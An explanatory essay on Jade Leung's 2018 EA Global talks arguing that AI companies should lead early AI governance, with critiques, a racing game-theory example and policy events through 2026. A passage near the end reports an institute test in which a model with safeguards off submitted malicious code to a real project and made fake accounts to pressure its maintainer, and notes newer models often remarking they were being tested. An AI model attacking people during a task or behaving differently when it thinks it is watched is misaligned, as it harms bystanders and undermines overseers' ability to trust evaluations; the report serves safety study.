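# Jade Leung's EA Global Talks on AI Governance and the Role of AI Companies

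## Jade Leung, EA Global and AI governance in 2018

Jade Leung is a researcher and British government official who works on AI governance, meaning the norms, processes and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In 2018, as a doctoral student at Oxford, she spoke several times at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series. In the best known of these talks, she argued that private AI labs rather than states should lead the first stage of governing advanced AI. By private AI labs she meant the companies and privately funded organisations at the front of AI research. In a workshop with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, she expressed doubts about what national security agencies and international institutions could contribute.

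Leung has since worked for a leading AI company and for the British government, and several of her 2018 statements about companies and states can now be checked against events.

### The conference and the research group

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Global is a weekend of talks, workshops and discussions for them. For 2018, EA Global (2018) announced just two conferences, in San Francisco in June and in London at the end of October, with content aimed at people already in the movement. AI was one subject among many. The conference talks posted that June on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, also cover pandemic pathogens, factory farming, universal basic income and wild animal suffering.

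Leung therefore skipped the case for worrying about advanced AI. At the start of the workshop she asked who knew the phrase "AI strategy", liked the response and moved on, although a questioner later remarked that many people there were new to the field.

She came to these events from the Governance of AI Program, or GovAI, a small group inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe co-directed it. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, an article for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, traces the group to a research centre of Bostrom's that dates from 2015, and describes how Dafoe divided its work into three parts. The first, the technical landscape, covered where AI research is heading and what that implies for governing it. The second, the politics of AI, covered how companies, governments and other groups pursue their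 own interests in the technology and what dangers follow. The third, which Dafoe called governance proper, covered what a good arrangement would look like and whose values it would reflect.

The group was small for such a large agenda, with five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates at the end of 2018 (GovAI, 2018). Its larger publications that year included Dafoe's research agenda for the field, a report on malicious uses of AI and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy. It also renamed itself the Center for the Governance of AI. In 2021 GovAI left the university and became an independent non-profit.

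Governments had done little by then. Creighton's examples of state activity are the United Arab Emirates' appointment of the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and a set of German guidelines on automated driving. Researchers were not much further along. Leung told Creighton that her group lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", because so much about the problem was uncertain. Her talks are therefore better read as hypotheses about who ought to act than as advice that a ministry or a company could have carried out immediately.

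### What Leung worked on

Leung trained as an engineer and then moved into international relations. In the workshop transcript *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (Leung and Baum), she introduced herself as studying the relationship between large multinational technology firms and governments, particularly the national security and defence arms of the United States and China. She wanted to know how these actors should cooperate and coordinate so that transformative AI (AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution) is safe and beneficial. At GovAI this work was called firm-government cooperation.

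In February 2019 Leung gave a talk in Cambridge titled *Who do we want to control human-level AI?* In the abstract, Leung (2019) asked readers whom they would rather see with access to such a system: the US government, Google, the Chinese government or Baidu, the Chinese search company. The choice of actors reflects a view about where power over AI lies, since two of the four are companies and none is an international body such as the United Nations.

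According to GovAI (2019), Leung completed her doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, in 2019. It examines how control over three earlier technologies of strategic importance (aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography) shifted as each matured. This research helps explain why much of the historical evidence in her company talk comes from biotechnology and cryptography. It may also explain why she confined her claim to the "formative stages" of governance, since if control shifts over time, who should lead first is a separate question from who should lead in the end.

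Leung also wrote about the role of governments. In 2018 she and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer published an article on the US Defense Department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The following year the two of them and Dafoe examined export controls, which some American policymakers wanted to use to keep a lead in AI. They read the history as showing that such controls work badly for technologies with both civilian and military uses unless governments apply them carefully, and that even then they are a niche tool.

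### The talks on record

Leung first spoke about private firms at EA Global in San Francisco, held on 8–10 June 2018 according to the EA Newsletter. Creighton gives no title for the talk but quotes the programme's description of it. According to the description, private firms were the only prominent actors to have declared an ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level), and they also led the most advanced research, so anyone planning for the governance of AI had to consider their role. The discussion also covered Google's engineers, who had recently published an open letter against selling AI to the government. Leung later recalled having been "pretty skeptical" at the time about how far technical staff can change a company's strategy.

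The workshop with Baum seems to have been part of the same conference. Its transcript gives only the year, but the EA Forum's archive lists it with other talks from the event under 8 June 2018, the day the conference opened in San Francisco. The two speakers debated two motions before an audience with some background and took questions throughout.

The talk on company leadership is harder to date and locate. The transcript, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), went online on 8 April 2019 and doesn't name a city. But Leung opens by describing a conference scene "in the year 2018", and a questioner mentions that Leung had last spoken at EA Global a few months before, just after the Google letter. There were only two EA Global conferences in 2018, so she probably gave the talk at the second, held at University College London on 26–28 October. The date matters a little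 for judging her predictions, because she was describing the world of late 2018 rather than spring 2019.

Leung's claim seems to have become stronger between June and October. According to Creighton, she argued in San Francisco in June that planners must include private firms, and by the London talk in October she was arguing that those firms should lead. Creighton's summary is brief, so Leung may have gone further in June than it suggests.

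GovAI lists a later talk by Leung, "How Can We See the Impact of AI Strategy Research?", at the 2019 EA Global conference in San Francisco, which ran from 21 to 23 June.

### Later posts

By February 2019 Leung was GovAI's head of research and partnerships, and GovAI's *Jade Leung* page says she helped found the group. She then became governance lead at OpenAI, where she worked on safety standards, international cooperation and regulation of the most advanced systems, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung* page. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she left in 2023 and became chief technology officer of the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, and its *Jade Leung* page gives her the same title. On 15 August 2025 the government announced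 that she would also advise Keir Starmer, dividing her time between Downing Street and the institute (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). Andy Burnham is now prime minister, and it is unclear whether she still holds both posts.

### What Leung meant by governance

Leung began the company talk by complaining that people at AI governance conferences use the word "governance" without quite knowing what they mean by it. She defined governance as a set of norms, processes and institutions that channels the behaviour of a group of actors towards solving a collective action problem on a global or transnational scale, and a governance regime as any particular set of this kind.

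A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Fishing is the standard example, though Leung did not use it. If several countries fish the same sea, all of them do better in the long run when everybody limits the catch. But each does better still by taking a little extra while the others hold back, and if they all take extra, the fish run out.

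Leung then listed the functions of a regime. The most familiar is setting rules, and here the fishing countries would agree on a quota. The second, which she called setting context, is creating common information, benchmarks and measurements. The countries need an agreed way of counting fish, because a quota is of little use if each of them trusts a different estimate of the stock. The third is implementation, which means getting actors to commit to particular steps and finding the resources they need to take them. Each country would pledge to keep to its share, and perhaps the richer ones would pay for the survey ships.

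The last function on the list is enforcement and compliance. In the example, inspectors would meet the boats in harbour and weigh the catch. Leung described this function only as making sure that actors do what they said they would do, and did not mention penalties. This loose definition allowed her to count companies' voluntary disclosures about their climate risks and carbon footprints as a compliance function later in the talk, which a stricter one would probably rule out.

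The countries in the fishing example know they want a stock of fish that lasts, but the desired outcome for AI is less clear. Leung described it as the robust, safe and beneficial development and deployment of advanced systems, and acknowledged that nobody knew what this meant in practice. It was still unclear how safe is safe enough, which benefits count, and who should receive them. She expected the answers to take a good while.

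To get around this difficulty, she proposed aiming first for intermediate outcomes, which are conditions that keep a good result within reach while people work out what a good result is. She gave two examples. The first is to avoid locking in a rigid regime before anyone has the information to design it well. The fishing countries could do this by resetting the quota after every count instead of fixing it for thirty years. The second is to involve enough stakeholders that the open questions aren't settled by a narrow group. In the fishing case, that might mean including the coastal towns as well as the fleet owners.

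These two aims can conflict, because a rule that needs many parties' consent is usually slow to change. The company talk emphasizes the first much more. Leung praises private labs mostly for their speed and adaptability, while an audience member raised the second aim by pointing out that labs are not democratic or representative institutions.

The definition also favors Leung's argument because it doesn't mention governments. If governance meant only legislation and regulation, states would have to lead it, as Leung acknowledged, because only they can pass laws. Under this definition governance is a list of functions, so a firm that sets a safety standard for its industry is governing too, even if nobody calls it that. The phrase "global or transnational" helps her argument further, since a single state's authority ends at its borders and cannot cover the whole of a problem that fits the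 definition. A reader who thinks governing requires a public mandate has grounds to object to the definition itself.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't defeat the argument. Scholars of global governance commonly use the word in this wide sense, and judging companies by the functions they can perform can count against them as well as for them. Leung said that companies cannot legislate and that good monitoring often needs an independent third party. The definition changes the question from "who has the right to govern AI?" to "who can do these jobs, and who would do them well?" She answered with three propositions: that states are ill-equipped to lead in the formative stages, that private AI labs are better placed to do so, and that those labs have, or could be given, reasons to do it in the public interest.

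## The case that companies can govern AI better than states

Leung's first two propositions amount to a comparison, because the weaknesses she finds in states are ones that she thinks private labs don't have.

### What Leung grants to states

Leung gave three reasons why people usually expect states to do the governing, and she accepted all of them. States are the only legitimate political authorities. Only they can pass laws and design regulation. They also have an explicit mandate to provide public goods, such as clean air, which private actors tend to undersupply because everyone can enjoy them without paying.

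A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Leung's talk thought she had conceded too much on legitimacy, and claimed that philosophers have largely given up trying to explain why governments have a unique right to coerce people. On this view, good laws justify a government, and companies can earn legitimate influence too. A major shipping firm, for example, deserves a say in port standards because its customers endorsed its expertise when they hired it. The comment overstates the agreement among philosophers, since many still defend democratic accounts of political authority. The shipping example also fits advanced AI poorly, because AI could harm people who never bought anything from the lab that built it.

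Leung didn't need to settle this point, because her argument is about how well states would govern AI, not their right to do so.

### Where states fall short

Leung began with globalisation, observing that many collective action problems now extend beyond any one state's jurisdiction, a difficulty she called the scale mismatch. Meanwhile, civil society groups and multinational companies have started to do some of the governing themselves, though nobody elected them. She suggested that a company's authority plausibly comes from its market power and its influence on public opinion, and that this authority affects what people do even if its legitimacy is debatable.

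Her next point is that technology changes faster than the laws written to govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. Laws and regulations treat a technology as fixed, while AI advances quickly and sometimes in jumps. Suppose a parliament spends two years writing rules for face-recognition software and gives companies two more years to comply. By then the companies may be selling software that writes code. The rules still bind the companies, but they don't cover the different dangers of the new product.

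Leung's last point is that governing an emerging technology well requires experts on staff who understand how uncertain its future is. Governments, she said, "are not the most technology-literate institutions", and she expected them either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late. An official who can't tell a serious warning from a false alarm can either treat every warning as serious or wait until somebody gets hurt.

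Some of these points are stronger than others. The rise of other governing bodies shows that states have lost their monopoly on governance, not that they govern badly. The pacing problem is a stronger objection, but mainly to detailed legislation. The lack of expertise depends on whom governments employ, which a determined government could change within a few years.

### What the labs have instead

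The second proposition is based on the claim that private labs lead AI research. Leung said that the major breakthroughs had come from companies, privately funded nonprofits and academic labs with strong links to industry. Such labs employ experts and see new results as they happen. She thought this would let them foresee the most plausible paths of the technology, at least slightly ahead of time, and design rules that adapt as it changes.

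She also argued that labs avoid the scale mismatch. Multinational companies have global supply chains, staff and markets, so they already deal with local, national and regional authorities, and in her view they do so far more easily than most other actors. A lab can apply a safety rule in all its offices at once, whereas a government that wants the same rule abroad has to negotiate.

However, a company that operates across borders still governs only its own products. Google can decide how to train its own systems, but it can't decide for Baidu. In the fishing example, a fleet owner with boats in every ocean may know more about the fish than any ministry does, but controls only those boats. The owner is also one of the people whose catch somebody has to limit. This is a serious gap in the argument, because Leung defined governance as solving a collective action problem, and competing AI labs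 face such a problem themselves. Her answer was that other actors would follow once the leading labs had shown what good governance looks like, but she said little about why a competitor who gains by holding out would follow.

Each lab knows its own systems very well but its rivals' much less well, because rivals have commercial reasons to keep secrets. An outside body to which every lab had to report could learn more about the industry as a whole than any one lab knows.

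Even if labs do know more, that alone doesn't show they should lead, because governments can hire researchers, pay for advice or require companies to disclose what they find. Leung also needs the premise that it is easier to make well-informed companies serve the public than to give public-minded governments the knowledge they need. Her third proposition, about company incentives, is meant to show that companies can be made to serve the public. She offers much less support for the claim that governments are harder to inform, beyond her remark about technological literacy.

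### Does regulation have to be rigid?

Another EA Forum commenter accused Leung of attacking a straw man by ignoring the best modern regulation while describing governance by industry too favorably. The commenter argued that a government can set high-level principles and leave the detailed rules to experts with backgrounds in industry and policy. Those experts might choose outcome-focused regulation, which sets the result a firm must show and lets the firm choose the method. They might also make senior managers legally responsible for failures, so that the people with the most inside knowledge have a personal reason to use it. The commenter cited Britain's regulators for fertility treatment and nuclear safety as examples.

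The objection is strong against the pacing problem. A law that requires only that companies demonstrate adequate precautions before releasing a system doesn't go out of date when the systems change, because companies have to produce a new demonstration for each one.

It is weaker against the point about expertise, because somebody in government still has to judge whether the demonstration is any good. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of experience of how reactors fail, but in 2018 nobody had comparable experience of advanced AI. Leung had already said that people didn't know how safe is safe enough, and a regulator can hardly focus on an outcome that nobody can define. The same ignorance would have hampered the labs, though, so it is not much of a reason to prefer them.

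The commenter concluded that industry may take a lead, but that governments can play a role of similar importance. Another reader proposed self-regulatory organisations, through which an industry polices its own members, as a natural extension of Leung's position. Such an organisation could at least address the weakest part of her argument, which is how governance by companies would reach beyond a single company.

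A later exchange on the same page is more telling because it involves one of Leung's colleagues. A reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with the talk two or three years on, and someone called Markus replied. This was probably Markus Anderljung, whom the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours later interviewed as GovAI's head of policy. The reply seems to date from 2021, since it mentions the comprehensive AI legislation that the European Commission proposed that April.

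Markus wrote that the situation was now quite different. AI policy was more prominent in politics and the media, companies and governments were under more pressure to act, and people had a better idea of which policies were sensible. These changes moved him away from the first two propositions, although he qualified the first with "insofar as we are still in the formative stages". Since governments were going to act anyway, he thought it made sense to try to steer them in good directions.

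He also doubted that it helps to ask who should lead AI governance as a whole. He thought companies were probably best placed to help develop standards that later inform legislation, but he didn't expect them to be the best judges of how the United States should update its antitrust law. He called these quick takes and guessed that others, including some at GovAI, might disagree. Still, dividing the question by area seems to improve on the talk. Leung's case is most convincing for technical standards, where inside knowledge matters most, and least convincing for rules on the power of the companies themselves.

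### What Leung found in her thesis

In her thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Leung tried to predict how control over AI would develop, whereas in the earlier talk she recommended who should lead.

Leung studied what she called strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, promise vast economic value and substantially affect national security. She rated seven candidates and chose the three that scored highest overall: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She excluded nuclear technology because its uses are too narrow, and microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low. Few people would give microprocessors that rating now, after years of American controls on chip exports.

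For each technology, she traced the goals, resources and constraints of three groups in the United States: the state, firms and researchers. The history has three phases. First, the state funds research that is too uncertain for private investors. Once products appear, firms take over most of the funding and innovation. Finally, a few large firms dominate the market and their conflicts with the state intensify, often after an accident, a case of misuse or the rise of a foreign rival.

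Part of this supports the talk, since in all three cases research funding shifted from the state to firms, which became better able to innovate. Leung put AI in the second phase from 2013 onwards and wrote that the American state had never developed comparable capacity of its own. She noted that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.1 billion and $13.9 billion on research and development in 2017, against $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in the 2019 federal budget. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets all of the companies' research spending against one part of the government's, but the general direction was clear enough.

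Other findings fit the talk less well. Only the state can write laws, and in biotechnology and cryptography it used this power more as each industry matured. Aerospace was heavily regulated from early on. In all three cases, the state tried harder over time to stop firms from spreading the technology abroad. Leung therefore rejected the idea that AI firms were too big to regulate. She predicted that the government would increasingly constrain them through laws, including export controls.

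Cryptography firms sometimes prevailed over the state, getting looser export rules in the 1990s and later limiting the government's compulsory access to decrypted data. But Leung's review of earlier research includes another reason to doubt that companies can lead alone. She cites Ronit and Schneider, who found that voluntary arrangements among private actors arise "in the shadow of the state" and need government recognition and regulation to work.

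The talk and the thesis are compatible if company leadership is temporary, as the phrase "formative stages" implies. In that case, a 2018 argument for company leadership would not necessarily support it in 2026.

The thesis is moderately good evidence for this pattern. It covers three cases from one country. Leung built her model from existing research and what she called general intuition, then refined it using the same cases, so it will fit them fairly well. She also warned that AI might be an exception, because its firms could become unprecedentedly powerful or because rivalry with China could lead the state to control them much more tightly. Events since 2019 are therefore a better test than the historical chapters.

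### The record to December 2026

The prediction about export controls came true. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

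This counts against the first proposition. The Commerce Department used powers it already had instead of waiting for Congress to write an AI law. The pacing problem slows down new legislation much more than an official with broad existing authority. The scale mismatch also looks smaller than it did in the talk. If all the leading labs are in a few countries, each of those governments can control a large part of a global technology from within its own borders.

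Leung had expected export controls to work poorly on software, as they had with cryptography. They may work better on Anthropic's models because Anthropic runs them on servers and can cut off access, whereas people could copy encryption programs and pass them on. The controls would be much less effective on a model that anyone can download.

This doesn't show that the department used its power well. Leung predicted early clampdowns by governments that don't understand the technology, and the withdrawal, which was reversed after 19 days, could be an example. Or officials may have found a real problem, which the company then fixed.

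The European Union fits the pacing argument better. An amendment to its AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the law before ChatGPT existed, and the earliest of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after that proposal.

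However, the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months later. Legislators can apparently move quickly when a harm is narrow and easy to describe. This suggests that uncertainty about what to require holds states back more than slowness does, and companies face that uncertainty too.

The point about expertise has weakened most over time, partly because of Leung's own work. She is chief technology officer of AISI, the British testing body, which now does research that a company would be glad to publish. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), by a team from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

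The institute also tests the most advanced models directly, with mixed results. In July 2026 it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

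The episode shows that government researchers can find and investigate dangerous behaviour in a leading company's model, but also that they can lose control of a test despite their expertise. Leung's contrast between informed labs and uninformed governments is still much too sharp for Britain in 2026. The institute can't build a model like Mythos 5, but it doesn't need to build one to judge it, just as aviation inspectors don't need to build aircraft. Unlike those inspectors, though, it can't block a release, because Britain has no dedicated AI law giving it that power.

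## Whether profit gives AI companies reason to govern well

If no authority can block a model's release, a lot depends on whether the company that built it has its own reasons to be careful. Leung's third proposition was that private AI labs already have some incentive to govern AI in ways that serve the public good, and that other people can strengthen this incentive.

### The argument from self-interest

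Leung assumed only that AI companies care about profit, and tried to show that pursuing it can lead them to do what the public wants.

Leung started from the cost of regulation to companies. American biotechnology companies had faced blanket bans on some products and lost sales to export controls, and firms in other industries had fought new rules in court. In hindsight, she thought, it would have been cheaper for them to help shape the rules early on. This gives a firm a reason to get involved in governance, but it doesn't show that the public would benefit. On that point, Leung argued that a firm hoping to avoid regulation will do in advance what regulators would otherwise make it do, which is roughly what is good for the public if that is what regulators want.

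A lab that expects a law requiring outside experts to test its models could hire such experts now and hope legislators decide the law is unnecessary. It could instead spend the money lobbying against the law, and Leung gave no reason to think that testing is usually cheaper. She also defined poor regulation as regulation that is costly for firms. But a rule can be costly because it is badly written or because it works, and a firm has reason to resist it either way.

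The argument is also hard to reconcile with her first proposition. A firm will only try to preempt regulation if it expects regulators to act, and a slow and poorly informed government gives it little reason to expect that.

For AI, Leung put more weight on public opinion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced a backlash over AI products that offended public values, and she thought they responded because they stood to lose customers, users and staff. In Future of Life Institute's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), a podcast recorded some months after the talk, she said that consumer pressure is inefficient because so many people have to act together, and that pressure from researchers and other employees works somewhat better because the company needs them. She also wanted people to reward companies for steps in the right direction instead of dismissing them all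 as "ethics washing", while civil society groups watched for companies that said one thing and did another.

GovAI was then working on a windfall clause, under which an AI developer promises to share its profits widely if they ever pass an extremely high threshold. This promise may be easier to get than most, because a company that doesn't expect to reach the threshold gives up very little by signing.

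Leung's last reason was that firms need working markets and stable societies, so a company that thinks far enough ahead should want to prevent an AI catastrophe. This is probably her weakest reason. A lab that slows down to make the world safer bears the full burden of the delay but shares the benefit with everybody, including its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that a company can't lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

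### How well the precedents hold up

Leung also argued that firms already do a good deal of governing. Her best example is companies that make DNA to order, which she said began checking orders for malicious uses on their own initiative, with US policy following a couple of years later. Events did happen in roughly that order. Five gene synthesis companies agreed on a common screening protocol in 2009, and the US Department of Health and Human Services published its guidance in October 2010.

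However, the guidance was voluntary, so a company that didn't want to screen could ignore it. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.), which Leung co-wrote, was still recommending that DNA synthesis companies screen for dangerous sequences. A customer turned away by one company can try another that doesn't screen, which limits what the careful companies can achieve.

Leung credited IBM and the security firm RSA with early cryptography research that brought strong encryption to market and later became the basis of American standards. The government was involved in IBM's work from the start. The National Bureau of Standards asked for proposals in 1973, IBM submitted a design, and the bureau published a version of it as the Data Encryption Standard in 1977. The National Security Agency also influenced the design, including the choice of a shorter key, which made the cipher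 easier to break. RSA fits Leung's account better. Companies built RSA's method into many commercial products, although the government chose a different one for its digital signature standard in 1994.

Encryption customers were paying for security, though. A firm whose product leaks secrets harms its own customers, who can stop buying from it, unlike the bystanders an AI system might harm.

Leung's climate example was that firms disclose their carbon footprints and climate risks without any law requiring it. Many did, but again with some involvement from public authorities. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up the industry task force that produced the best-known framework for reporting climate risk. Britain made such reporting compulsory for its largest companies from 2022. Disclosure is also a modest achievement, since a company can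 report its emissions accurately while they rise.

The wider evidence on self-regulation is similar. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a US chemicals industry programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. A likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. These precedents support a weaker claim than Leung's: firms can often design good practices before the state does, but need the state to make everybody follow them.

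### What the audience asked

Several questioners pressed Leung on whether companies would respond to public pressure. One pointed out that Google had stopped selling AI to the military after its engineers objected, while Microsoft had said it would sell. Leung wasn't surprised. She said some technology companies are sensitive to their public image, while others sign defence contracts for years without anyone noticing. In her view, some companies plausibly care about safety and ethics, and some don't and "can get away with it". She expected a few companies to lead and the rest to follow if it became necessary.

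Another questioner asked about small companies, mentioning Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that closed after its misuse of Facebook data came to light. Leung thought small firms had little influence on governments but could somewhat influence bigger firms that want to buy them. Her example was DeepMind, which had changed how people at Google saw AI safety after Google acquired it.

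Leung was also asked why companies should be trusted with bigger problems if they hadn't stopped their algorithms from discriminating. She replied that pressure on companies has to be strong enough and of the right kind, and that she wasn't certain why it had fallen short here. One difficulty was that researchers disagreed even about what it means for an algorithm to be fair, which made it hard to show that a company had failed.

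That answer should worry anyone who relies on public pressure to make advanced AI safe, because safety is at least as hard to measure. Askell and colleagues note that consumers can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than that of aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor strategy if a single failure might be catastrophic.

The last questioner accepted everything in the talk but worried that labs are not democratic or representative. Leung said that one could choose to give up some democratic control in exchange for speed and better-designed rules. She added that only a handful of labs matter, so people could try to persuade their founders individually, and that some founders had spoken about these issues publicly and consistently. But she admitted that public pressure sometimes fails, and said that what to do if a lab went wrong anyway was "a problem that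 I haven't figured out how to solve."

This is a large concession, because an official who governs badly can lose an election or a court case, and Leung offered no comparable check on a founder who changes his mind. Later, on the Future of Life Institute podcast, she said that relying on founders to be good people is "not a very robust strategy", although she thought it was working for the moment.

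Leung said in the talk that companies need to lead on AI governance but are not sufficient, partly because their interests can diverge from the public's. She wanted a regime led by the private sector but "publicly engaged and publicly accountable". She discussed company leadership in some detail but barely explained how the public accountability would work.

### What competition does to the incentives

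Even a lab that wants to be careful has to consider its rivals. Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are racing to release similar models, and each can spend six months on safety testing or skip it. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome, first to Alpha and then to Beta.

| | Beta tests | Beta skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Alpha skips** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

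If Beta tests, Alpha gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If Beta skips, Alpha gets 1 by testing and 3 by skipping. Alpha does better by skipping in both cases. The same is true of Beta, so they both skip and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by testing.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which here means the probability *p* that Alpha assigns to Beta testing. The other four correspond to Alpha's payoffs in the table:

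- a larger gain when both companies test (the 6)
- a smaller loss from testing alone (the 1)
- a smaller reward for skipping while the other company tests (the 8)
- a worse result when both skip (the 3)

With the original numbers, testing is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 1, to Alpha. Skipping is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 3. Skipping is worth 2 more whatever *p* is, so trust makes no difference to Alpha's choice.

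Suppose the public pressure Leung was counting on leads customers to leave a company that skips testing, but only when they have a more careful rival to go to. That reduces the 8 to 5 and leaves the 3 unchanged, so skipping is worth 2*p* + 3 and testing is the better choice if *p* is above two thirds. Public pressure can therefore work, but only if each company is already fairly confident that the other will test. A fine of 3 for skipping would instead reduce the 8 to 5 and the 3 to 0. Skipping would then be worth 5*p*, which is always less than the 5*p* + 1 from testing, so Alpha would test even if it were sure that Beta wouldn't.

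The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Real companies meet repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that cheats, and their staff may care about more than money. Being first to market is also sometimes worth little, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. But Alpha and Beta can each see what the other is doing, while real labs may not know how thoroughly a rival has tested. Drug companies have similar reasons to hurry, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, lawsuits and the market penalize their failures.

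Leung's GovAI colleague Markus reconsidered the talk in about 2021 and had a similar doubt, though he didn't use game theory. He agreed that companies have prosocial incentives, which others can strengthen, but he wasn't sure that these outweigh the companies' other incentives. He also didn't think Leung had ever expected companies such as Facebook, Amazon or Google to act in the public interest on balance.

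### How Leung's 2023 papers divided the work

By 2023 Leung was working at OpenAI, and two papers she co-wrote there gave governments a much larger role than the talk had. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to give enough protection against the most capable models. Developers would try out safety practices, and a wider group including academics and consumer representatives would turn the good ones into standards. Governments would ensure that regulators could see what developers were doing, through required disclosures, audits and whistleblower protection.

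For enforcement, the paper discusses a supervisory authority that could impose fines, and licences to release or even develop a powerful model. It treats licensing as warranted only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the systems of 2023. Its more than twenty authors don't all endorse every claim in it, but it lists Leung among the main contributors.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) propose that developers share the testing of models with outsiders. Developers would examine whether a model can cause extreme harm, for example through cyberattacks, and whether it is inclined to. They would do much of this work themselves because they know their models best and have the fullest access to them. They would also let outside researchers study the model, and independent auditors would judge whether it is safe to release. If the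 results are worrying, the developer should delay or pause training. In a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

This is close to what the talk's caveat implied, but it changes who makes the final decision. The 2023 papers still draw on the labs' expertise but, unlike the talk, don't rely on others following the labs' example.

### The incentives in 2025 and 2026

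Events have since tested each part of the proposition, starting with competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development of its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. The company explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Alpha reasons the same way when it expects Beta to skip. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* places the change amid threats from the US Defense Department, so competition may not have been the only pressure.

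Other companies have retreated as well. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, says that Anthropic led in five of six areas, but that the index found companies reversing earlier bans on military use and abandoning their own red lines. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry failed on existential threats. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its criteria may be demanding, but Anthropic's change of policy is a matter of record.

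The evidence on whether companies help shape good rules is more mixed. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill governing the most powerful AI systems, including Anthropic's own (Anthropic, 2025). Leung's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, which makes particular sense for a company that would like its rivals to face the same rules.

A year later, Anthropic looked less public-spirited. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and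 no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the government but wouldn't need a licence, and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, so the company had an obvious interest in limiting the department's power to force such withdrawals.

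After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Public pressure therefore had some effect, but Stanciuc reports no similar promise on the critics' main complaints, which were about the conditions for blocking a model and the licensing of evaluators.

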